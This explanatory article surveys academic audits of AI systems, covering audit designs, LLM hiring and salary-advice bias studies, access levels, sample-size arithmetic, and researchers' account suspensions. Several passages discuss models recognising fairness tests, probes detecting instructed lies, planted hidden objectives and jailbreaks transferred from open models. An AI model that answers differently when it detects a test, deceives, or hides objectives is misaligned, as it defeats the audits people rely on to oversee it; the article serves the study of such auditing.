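# Academic audits of AI systems: access, incentives and publication

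## What is an academic audit of an AI system, and how is it done?

An academic audit of an AI system is a systematic test, by university researchers who did not build the system, that aims to answer a stated question about its behaviour. The question might be whether a chatbot advises women to ask for lower pay than men, or whether a search engine puts its owner's other products first. The researchers feed the system inputs they have chosen, or collect outputs that other people received, and analyse the results to answer the question. Each user normally sees only their own results, so unequal treatment can go unnoticed by everyone it affects until somebody compares many cases.

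In a review of the field, *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) similarly defines an audit as an empirical study that investigates a public algorithmic system for potentially problematic behaviour. Of the 123 papers that passed a first screening, only 62 met this definition. The excluded papers included proposals for new fairness measures, simulations of hypothetical recommendation engines, interviews about how people experience an algorithm, and histories of how engineers had built one, none of which tests what a working system does.

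Audits resemble benchmarking, red teaming and companies' internal testing, but differ from each. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare many models on one scale. An auditor starts with a question about a particular system and designs a test to answer it, often borrowing benchmark materials. Red teaming means deliberately trying to provoke failures, and one success is enough, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. An auditor usually wants to know how often a failure occurs in ordinary use, and whom it affects. A company's own testers may use all of these techniques with far better access than any outsider, but the company chooses the question and decides whether to share the findings outside the company.

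### Who counts as an auditor

The simplest way to classify auditors is by who employs or pays them. A first-party audit is done by the company that makes the product, a second-party audit by a consultancy it hires, and a third-party audit by someone the company neither employs nor hires. Most academics are third-party auditors, as are investigative journalists, campaign groups and government bodies. Some government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test models before release using access that developers agree to give, so they depend on the developers' cooperation, unlike a journalist with an ordinary account.

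The literature has no settled terms for an auditor's relationship to the company being audited. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a consultancy that a company pays to examine its system an "external" auditor, while *AI auditing* (2024) calls it "internal" because it has a contract with the company. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) would call at least some such work third-party, and gives the example of the non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), "second-party" can mean a different team inside the same company. Readers told that a system has passed a "third-party audit" therefore still need to find out who paid for it.

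Some writers would not call academic studies of AI systems audits. Raji and colleagues credit academics, journalists and non-profits with exposing serious weaknesses in AI systems, but observe that such work is "not conventionally considered audits". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the term in its title for rigorous third-party checks of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Almost no university study would meet that definition. Both usages are modelled on financial auditing, which has agreed standards and a right to see the books, whereas academic auditors took the term from a different source.

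### The résumé experiments

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the "audit study" in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014, *Auditing Algorithms*). In the in-person version, researchers have matched testers, such as one Black and one White, pose as customers or applicants and record how people treat them. One weakness is that no two people match in everything but race. Another is that testers know the purpose of the study and may behave accordingly.

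Fictitious paperwork avoids both problems. In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2004 as *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with résumés from invented applicants. They started with real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names, and swapped schools and employers between the two cities so that no real person was recognisable. They took distinctively Black and distinctively White first names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names that failed this check, such as Maurice and Jerome. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés and randomly chose which one in each pair carried a Black name. Voicemail boxes recorded the employers' replies.

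The researchers sent 4,870 résumés to more than 1,300 advertisements. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, and those with Black names 6.45 per cent. The gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate for White names from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent, but for Black names only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

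Names were assigned at random, so the same résumé went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, and only the name can explain the average difference. The measurement is narrow, though. Bertrand and Mullainathan counted invitations to interview rather than jobs or wages, and they reached only employers who advertised in newspapers. They also varied names, which are an imperfect proxy for race. Nearly every audit of a language model that uses names has the same problem.

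A much larger successor, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, covered more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, with large differences between firms. The average gender gap was not statistically significant, but it varied even more between companies than the racial gap did. An average across a market can hide discrimination by employers who favour opposite groups, which is a reason to test organisations one at a time.

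### Designs for auditing a platform

Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying this method to internet platforms in 2014. They noted that the housing researchers had wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords and had little interest in any particular one. Online, however, a single company may handle nearly all of a country's searches, so the auditor ends up investigating that company, much as a reporter or prosecutor would, and should expect it to resist. They described five designs: code audits, user audits, scraping, sock puppets and crowdsourcing. Later researchers have kept the general scheme but changed some of the categories.

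In a **code review**, the researcher obtains the program and works out what it does. American Airlines' SABRE reservation system listed the airline's own flights ahead of better ones, and in 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board set a precedent by ordering such systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. Reading the code lets a researcher see the rules directly rather than guess them from results, but it does not show how the rules behave on real data. A discriminatory program is unlikely to contain an explicit line such as "if not white, reject". When Reddit published part of its ranking code, experienced programmers disagreed publicly about what it did, and some ran data through it to find out. Language models are even harder to review this way because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers rather than written rules.

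In an audit by **scraping or API queries**, the researcher writes a script that sends a system many requests and stores the replies. The script uses either the public website or an API, an interface that lets one program send inputs to another and receive its outputs. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used the website to count 76,897 micro-genres in Netflix's catalogue. The researcher controls the wording, timing and number of requests. However, the results leave out anything the system does differently for a person with a history of using it, and a company may offer no API or restrict it severely. Sandvig and colleagues also thought scraping was a poor way to identify causes, since the script only collects what is there. That objection is weaker for language models, because the auditor writes the whole input and can vary one name at random while holding every other word constant, as in a résumé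 experiment.

**Sock-puppet accounts.** To study personalisation, researchers write programs that pose as users. They give each account a profile, perhaps with a location and a browsing history, and compare what the platform shows to accounts that differ in one respect. They can assign traits that real people might be unwilling to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. However, the puppets may not resemble real users. Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017), in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, point out that without a comparison against real users, nobody can tell whether an effect exists outside the artificial profiles. False accounts may also disturb the system under study. Bandy has a separate category, the "carrier puppet", for tests whose effects can spill over onto real users. Fake accounts, like scraping, can also bring legal trouble.

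*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024), a review of 176 audits of online platforms, drops the distinction between scraping and sock puppets. Modern websites are so complicated that researchers often need browser automation even to collect impersonal results. Urman et al. find it more useful to distinguish audits by whether the researchers imitated a user with particular characteristics.

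The design Sandvig and colleagues liked best uses **paid or volunteer testers**. It resembles the sock-puppet audit, but people recruited online replace the programs. They run the searches the researchers give them and send back the results. They can pretend to be someone else, which restores some of the experimenter's control. The drawbacks are the testers' wages and the work of recruiting enough of them.

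In **data donation**, real users give researchers records of what a system showed them, either by exporting their histories or by installing software that keeps a log. Bodo and colleagues, at the University of Amsterdam, built a browser plug-in called Robin that sent a consenting user's web traffic through a server, which copied and filtered it so that the team could see the news items, advertisements and prices each person received. They planned to recruit 1,600 members of an established Dutch survey panel. Most of the engineering difficulty was in limiting what Robin collected. It recorded only websites on an approved list, and filters were meant to remove passwords, card numbers and private correspondence. It could not record what people saw on their phones.

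Donated records show what people actually saw on a platform, which sock-puppet accounts cannot do, but the researcher has no control over how those people used it. If women in the sample see fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs, the platform may be treating them differently, or they may have searched for different things, and researchers can seldom tell which from the records alone. The data also exclude people who decline to take part.

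**Surveys of users.** The researcher can ask people what a platform showed them. This doesn't disturb the platform or break its terms of service, and it can capture attitudes that logs don't record. It provides the weakest evidence about the system of any of these designs, because people misremember, and they misreport when a question has a socially approved answer. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50 per cent in studies that compared such answers with measured behaviour. They admit that calling this design an "audit" may be a stretch, and Bandy excluded studies that dealt only with users' experiences and perceptions.

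### One audit from question to result

Auditors of language models mostly use API queries and the design of the résumé experiment. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, kept that design almost unchanged. They showed each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except for their names, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, about the same as the overall gap among the 108 American employers. The 13 later models showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names.

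Job seekers also consult chatbots, and the possible harm there is less obvious. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested in two stages whether models give women and men different advice on negotiating a job offer.

For the first, they needed realistic questions, so they modelled theirs on those of managers who had used an AI negotiation coach in executive courses at two American universities. They then sent 6,000 queries in which the user stated a gender, one of two ages and one of three occupations, and little else. From the open-ended replies they extracted the recommended salary and a list of other terms the user might negotiate, such as childcare and severance pay. Users who said they were men received salary recommendations $2,408 higher on average.

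In the second, stricter stage, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and sent 80,000 queries, split equally among Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. This time, only a first name and matching pronouns suggested gender. Each model had to recommend a target salary and a range, then rank 25 employment terms by importance. The fixed list made the models comparable but limited their advice on terms to those 25 items.

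All four models recommended more money for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude, with a pooled average of $5,820. That average deserves little weight because Claude accounts for most of it, and the mean gap for the other three is roughly $2,500. Born and colleagues also emphasize the shared direction of the gaps over the pooled figure.

The rankings also differed by gender. The odds that a model ranked remote or hybrid work as more important were 2.3 times as high for a woman as for a man, and the ratio for parental leave was almost the same. Stock options and help with relocation tended to rank higher for men. To test whether this followed a stereotype, the researchers asked 500 American adults to rate how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more a term suggested caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women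 (the rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match).

The direction of this finding looks solid, since it held for stated and implied gender and in every model in the second stage. The study does not show whether users follow the advice. It covers only American jobs and questions in English, and its second stage used only names that sound White. It also does not establish that these models disfavour women in general. In the yes-or-no hiring test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant gender gap, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured women. The two results are compatible, because screening an applicant and advising one are different tasks, but someone who read only one of the papers would get the wrong idea of the models.

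*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) gives reasons to interpret audit results cautiously. The researchers sent five models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, asking in turn for a rating, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking. None of their 36 planned demographic comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the rankings, being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured there. When asked in an open question what an undisguised test was for, the models identified it as a check for fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. A model that recognises a test may answer differently than it would in ordinary use.

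They also caught a mistake in one of their side experiments. New wording seemed to reverse the racial gap, but they then noticed that the Black and White names had appeared on different applications. When they compared results on comparable applications, the effect almost disappeared. They recommend that auditors use several question formats, check that the groups are tested on the same material, and plant a bias of known size to see whether the method detects it. Their own method reliably detected only the larger planted biases, so it could have missed a small real disparity.

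### Levels of access

All three teams had only black-box access to the models, meaning they could send inputs and see outputs. An auditor with grey-box access also sees some internal quantities, typically the probabilities behind an output. In a hiring test, these would show how close a "yes" came to being a "no". An auditor with white-box access can inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input). Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.3 70B, so white-box study of that model needs no special permission, but Anthropic does not release Claude's weights.

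Two other kinds of access concern the company's records more than the running model. Access to documents includes design decisions, internal test results and the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. Access to training data lets an auditor search or sample the material the model learned from.

*Pragmatic auditing* treats an auditor's independence and access as separate dimensions. An independent examiner may see everything during a certification, while an academic with no ties to the company may see only what any customer sees. Because their access was limited, Born and colleagues could not tell whether the pay gap they measured came from the training data, the later stage in which human feedback shapes a model's answers, hidden instructions, or the way the system samples its words.

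## How much can an auditor learn from each kind of access?

An auditor who can only send queries can still measure discrimination well, provided the queries are numerous and varied enough. Many fairness audits estimate the demographic parity gap, the difference between the rates at which a system gives two groups the favourable answer. If a hiring model accepts 52 per cent of applicants with White names and 47 per cent of applicants with Black names, the gap is 5 percentage points. This measure does not adjust for qualifications, so a gap among real applicants could reflect real differences between them. Auditors therefore prefer matched applications that differ only in the name.

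Part of any measured gap is luck. A model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a different batch of applications would have produced slightly different rates. The standard error measures how far the result would typically stray from the true gap if the auditor repeated the whole exercise with fresh queries. For n independent queries per group, and favourable rates p₁ and p₂, it is:

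SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

Researchers call a gap statistically significant at the 5 per cent level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. An audit of a system with no gap would still find a statistically significant one about one time in twenty.

### How many queries are enough

To plan an audit, the researcher picks the smallest gap worth finding, δ, and the chance of detecting it if it exists, known as the power and usually set at 80 per cent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two language models. It works equally well for comparing one model's treatment of two groups:

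n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. When both rates are near 50 per cent, the term in square brackets is about 0.5. Detecting a 5-point gap then takes 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 independent queries per group. A 2-point gap takes about 9,800, because the number of queries is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. With 1,570 queries per group, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so a measured gap has to exceed 3.5 points to be significant. A true gap of 5 points will produce a significant result four times in five.

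An auditor needs fewer queries to detect a gap of the same size when the rates are far from 50 per cent. By this formula, about 1,130 résumés per group would have been enough to detect the callback gap in the 2004 résumé experiment (9.65 against 6.45 per cent). The researchers sent more than twice as many.

By the same arithmetic, an auditor who sends 100 queries per group, with rates near 50 per cent, has only about an 11 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point gap. The auditor will usually find no significant difference whether or not the gap exists, so that result offers little reassurance.

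Testing for many gaps at once makes false alarms more likely. If the 36 comparisons that Vohra and Ravikiran planned were independent and the models had no bias, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 84 per cent. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests, which raises the number of queries needed to detect a 5-point gap from 1,570 per group to about 3,260. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses corrections that require fewer queries and applies them to every pairwise comparison, including any that a researcher might have preferred to leave out.

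Matching applications reduces the number an auditor needs. When the same application is submitted under two names, its strengths and weaknesses affect both answers and largely cancel out in the difference. By Miller's formula for paired comparisons, a correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable sets of scores halves the variance of the difference. The reduction can be much greater with yes-or-no decisions. If a model treats the two versions differently in one pair out of ten, about 300 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point gap.

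### Why repeating a prompt adds little

The formula counts independent queries, and repeating a query does not add to that count. An auditor who submits a single application 1,570 times under each of two names gets a very precise estimate of how the model treats that application. But the auditor wants the average gap over all the applications the system could receive, and another application might show no gap or the opposite one.

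Miller separates the variation between questions from the randomness in the model's answers to any one question. Repeating questions reduces only the effect of that randomness. If the chance of a yes is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across applications, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds. On that assumption, an auditor who submits 157 applications ten times each gets 1,570 answers that are as informative as about 390 independent ones. More repetition could not raise that number above 471.

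Prompts that share material cause a similar problem. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, contains 250 problems, each in ten languages. When Miller treated the versions of a problem as a cluster, the standard error was 1.88 times the naive figure. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times the naive figure, which means the naive calculation overstated the effective sample size about ninefold. An auditor who puts hundreds of names on a handful of résumé templates faces the same risk, and should count templates as well as queries.

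If a model answers in one word, an auditor with grey-box access can use the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling answers. This removes the randomness within each question. In Miller's example, it cuts the variance by two-thirds, as much as tripling the number of applications would. The method fails for models that reason at length before answering, because the probability of the final word depends on the preceding reasoning.

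Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely word, is a poor substitute. A model that would answer yes 60 per cent of the time then answers yes every time. Miller shows that this can triple the variation between questions. The auditor also ends up testing a setting that ordinary users may never encounter.

Some errors do not shrink when the auditor asks more questions. Auditors often use a second language model to score open-ended replies, and both the choice of this "judge" and the wording of the prompts affect the result. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that conventional standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than corrected ones in applications to safety and political ideology. In a safety test with 141 items, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent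 of the variance in the final score, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5 per cent.

Adding more items under one judge can even make matters worse, because the reported margin of error keeps narrowing around a score that the judge has biased. In the safety test, using three judges and three wordings halved the standard error at nine times the cost. A far larger design, at 120 times the original cost, reduced it by only another 5 per cent. For an academic with a fixed budget, a few different judges are therefore better value than thousands of repeated calls. However, several judges can share the same mistake, and only a check against human ratings or known answers would expose it.

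### The case for black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor should always have at least black-box access, because the other things a company might offer do not determine what its system does. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the settings and the learning method, and so can the same training procedure or the same architecture without its learned weights. An auditor who sees only these can spot warning signs but cannot attribute a behaviour to the product, whereas the finished model's answers to queries are direct evidence about that model.

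They also see practical advantages in queries, which reveal less of a company's technology than its code or weights would. Auditors can use them to test situations that have not yet arisen, such as an unusual applicant or an unreleased product. They can run the same test on different systems and repeat it after an update, whereas an auditor who studies a model's internals may have to start over when the design changes. A model can also process thousands of applications cheaply, which human recruiters could not do.

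Cen and Alur do not claim that black-box access is always enough. An auditor cannot use it to learn what the developers intended or whether they took reasonable care, and it may not help a person find out why a system rejected them. Facebook is an example of what documents can add. Around 2017, the company's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". Its own data scientists later found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Outsiders might have measured the spread of angry posts, but the weighting itself was a number in the company's records.

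How much evidence an auditor needs also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. A system complies if its parity gap is no larger than a tolerance set by the regulator, say 5 points. Presuming compliance puts the burden of proof on the auditor, so the company gains by disclosing as little as possible, whereas presuming non-compliance gives the company a reason to supply data.

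New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but do not specify whether the audit should presume that the tool complies. A significance test can only reject the assumption it starts from. If an audit presumes compliance, it can therefore fail to prove that a fair tool is unfair, but it cannot provide statistically significant evidence that the tool is fair.

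### What queries cannot reach

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a system can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. They have to guess which inputs matter, and their guesses shape the results. They can easily miss rare failures, such as a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Queries also do not show which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot refuses a request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the reply. Asking the chatbot to explain itself does not solve this, because language models' explanations often do not match how they reached their answers.

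White-box access allows a more directed search for failures. With the weights, a researcher can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use the results to choose which inputs to try next. The researcher can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. Academics can do some of this without a company's permission by working on openly available models. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on such models and then transferred.

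Casper and colleagues also argue that a model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent, whereas queries can only reveal instances of it. Their example is a model that might flatter its users' politics. A black-box auditor could test many conversations and find no flattery, but the model might still flatter a user in the next one. A white-box auditor could train a classifier to guess from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model's answers do not depend on the user's politics.

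The argument is sound, but the evidence would be harder to interpret than the example suggests. A classifier may fail because it is too weak to find information the model holds, and if it succeeds, the model may still not use that information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" puts as much weight on access to a company's records, code and training data, which it calls "outside-the-box" access, as on access to a model's internals. Researchers who searched popular public datasets found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that earlier users had overlooked. An auditor who knows which tests a company has already run can spend time on others. Records also let an auditor trace a fault to the decision that caused it, which the study of salary advice by Born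 and colleagues did not do.

Companies object that such access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated and propose several safeguards. A company could let auditors run white-box analyses through a restricted API, so that the weights never leave its servers, although designing an API that is both flexible and secure was still an unsolved problem when Casper and colleagues wrote. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. For unrestricted access, they could work in a secure room on the company's premises, under confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors. The International Atomic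 Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities under similar arrangements.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Cen and Alur ask what minimum access an auditor needs, while Casper and colleagues ask what a thorough audit requires. Much of the case for white-box access concerns rare or hidden failures, but an auditor can detect an average difference between two groups by collecting enough outputs. Neither paper measures how much each extra level of access helps an auditor.

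### Measuring what access is worth

Two years later, Cen returned to the question with an experiment. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho varied access, data and compute in three audit tasks. Access ranged from the system's output alone, to the score or probabilities behind it, to its hidden layers, which are the successive stages of calculation between input and output. Data was the number of queries or transcripts, and compute was the size of the "probe", a small neural network that they trained to carry out the audit. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

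**Estimating a fairness gap.** The team trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. Each classifier took five inputs, one of which marked group membership. The team rewarded or penalised unequal treatment during training to give the classifiers a wide range of parity gaps. The probe then estimated each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries and their responses.

Extra queries reduced the average error much more than access to the classifier's internals did. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, extra queries cut the error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points. The outputs already contain what an auditor needs to measure a parity gap, because the gap is the difference between two averages of those outputs.

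**Detecting substituted answers.** For the second task, the researchers trained 1,500 similar classifiers and tested whether the probe could distinguish genuine responses from substituted ones. Half the responses it received were genuine, and the other half were the classifier's answers to a different input.

They scored the detector by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen substituted answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

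When the probe had access only to yes-or-no outputs, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how much data or compute it had. A "yes" alone does not show which question produced it. Averaged over all budgets, the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

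This result qualifies Cen and Alur's claim that the answers in a black-box audit are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The guarantee holds only if the answers come from the system that the public uses, and an auditor may not be able to tell from the answers alone whether they do. An academic who tests through an ordinary customer account faces less of this risk than an auditor whom the company can identify.

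**Detecting lies.** The third task used four real language models with downloadable weights: Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In each one, a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

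The table gives the average AUROC for the four models, using the largest probe.

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one hidden layer accounted for most of the improvement, and deeper layers added little. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 scored by an auditor with 100 transcripts and one layer. The 0.90 score used word probabilities, which require grey-box access; the score with strictly black-box access was 0.86. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

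Results for individual models varied considerably around these averages. The AUROC from reply text alone, with a smaller probe and 3,000 transcripts, was 0.91 for Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for the missing layers. An access rule that suited one model could therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be unreliable when lies are rare. One that scores 0.98 might catch 90 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest replies. If one reply in a hundred is a lie, out of 10,000 replies it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest ones, so about 85 per cent of the replies it flagged would be honest.

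The probes' scores also fell sharply on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on instructed deception and tested them, without retraining, on three other kinds, in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, chose the wrong option on such a question, or misdescribed its own character. With all the data and all the layers, the average AUROC dropped from 0.99 to 0.67.

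Probes that could see hidden layers scored 0.49 on wrong choices by Llama and 0.47 on those by Mistral, no better than chance. Probes that saw only text and word probabilities did slightly better on those lies, at 0.57 and 0.56. When probes could see hidden layers, training them on more transcripts also lowered their average score on new lies. This is probably because the probes had partly learned to recognise a model that had been told to deceive, and extra access and data tuned them more closely to that situation. An auditor looking for a kind of lie that nobody has collected examples of should not expect a score near 0.99.

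### How far these results carry

The classifiers in the first two tasks are much simpler than a commercial product. They take five numbers, one of which labels the person's group. A real hiring system may read a whole résumé, infer group membership from a name or a school, and combine several models with filters and hidden instructions. The company may change any of these during the audit. The researchers also knew the true gap in every classifier and used 1,155 of them to train the probe, but no outside auditor has a thousand similar products with known gaps.

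The percentage-point gains therefore cannot serve as estimates for a commercial system. The reasoning behind them should still apply: an auditor can estimate a property of outputs from the outputs alone, but cannot prove where a single yes-or-no answer came from using only that answer.

The lie-detection results come from four full-sized language models, none of them a frontier model. The results probably understate what a black-box auditor could do. The probe received the reply as a compressed count of its words and had no facts about the world to check it against, whereas a person or another language model could check whether Bishkek is a city. Real auditors can also ask follow-up questions, while the probes worked from recorded transcripts. Goyal and colleagues accept that other methods might do better with the same resources, and describe their scores as a lower bound. Parrack, Attubato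 and Heimersheim (2026) found only a weak advantage for white-box lie detectors over black-box ones.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over access, data and compute together. A company that will not open its model might offer more queries instead. That looks like a fair exchange if the auditor is measuring a parity gap, and the sample-size formula gives the number of queries to ask for. More queries would be worthless for detecting substituted answers, because no quantity of yes-or-no outputs raised the probe above chance.

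In all three tasks the auditor knew what to look for. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game that came closer to a search for an unknown fault. They planted a hidden objective in a language model and asked auditors to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues, auditors with the model's weights and training data found it, but the team limited to an API did not.

This result supports Casper and colleagues' argument on the kind of problem where it is strongest. But the successful auditors had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which of the two mattered. If it was the data, a company could have enabled the discovery without showing anyone its weights. The failure of a single API team is also weak evidence that the objective could not be found through queries. And all the teams had an advantage that auditors of commercial systems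 lack, because there was certainly something to find.

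## What can happen to researchers who test a system without permission?

A researcher who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account has agreed to the company's terms of service, and some standard audit techniques break them. Losing the account is the penalty that AI researchers have documented most clearly. Lawsuits are rarer, and the best-known ones came from a social media company rather than an AI developer.

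### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic each have one contract for their chatbots and another for their APIs. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, forbid ChatGPT users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", try to discover the models' "underlying components", or "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also prohibit scraping, reverse engineering and bypassing protective measures. ConductAtlas, which archives such documents, found the October 2025 version of Anthropic's terms still in place on 21 October 2026.

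Bulk testing through an API mostly avoids these bans. Anthropic, for example, exempts anyone with an API key from its rule against bots. Sock-puppet accounts are harder to defend, because Anthropic and OpenAI both require accurate registration details and restrict operating their chatbots with scripts. Even a plug-in that copied volunteers' conversations could breach OpenAI's ban on automatic extraction.

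Auditors who want to stay within the rules therefore tend to test the API, which may lack the chatbot's hidden instructions, filters and memory of earlier conversations. To find out what ordinary users see, an auditor has to collect answers by hand, ask volunteers to send in theirs, or risk breaking the contract.

Testing a model's safeguards is risky by either route. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model ignore its restrictions, so by definition it gets around a safety measure. OpenAI also requires its business and API customers to follow its usage policies. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) noted that developers did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to look for threats to US national security.

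One clause in Anthropic's terms forbids conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". An accurate study showing that Claude gives biased advice could do so, and the clause makes no exception for honest criticism. A researcher accused of breaching it would have to argue that the company's belief was unreasonable.

### How companies suspend accounts

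OpenAI may close an account if it decides that the user broke its rules, or that the use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". Anthropic reserves the right to suspend access at any time without notice. Either company can cut off access in the middle of an experiment, and a researcher who relies on the same account for other work loses access for that work too.

Companies may suspend the researchers' accounts. The main report of this comes from Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), who test AI systems themselves. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, they reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't count the cases or judge whether the companies acted reasonably.

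The exception is Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper, who had shown that the image generator Midjourney could produce close copies of existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars because they got no refund, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

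Information about appeals has become somewhat easier to find. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven developers they reviewed, and Anthropic was not among the three. Anthropic now publishes figures on its appeals. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every nine appeals.

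These totals cover every kind of user, and nobody outside the company knows how many were researchers. At about 63,000 bans a day, staff can hardly have examined each account first, and a filter that looks for hateful prompts will also catch people who study hate speech. A suspension is therefore weak evidence of retaliation unless there is other evidence of a motive.

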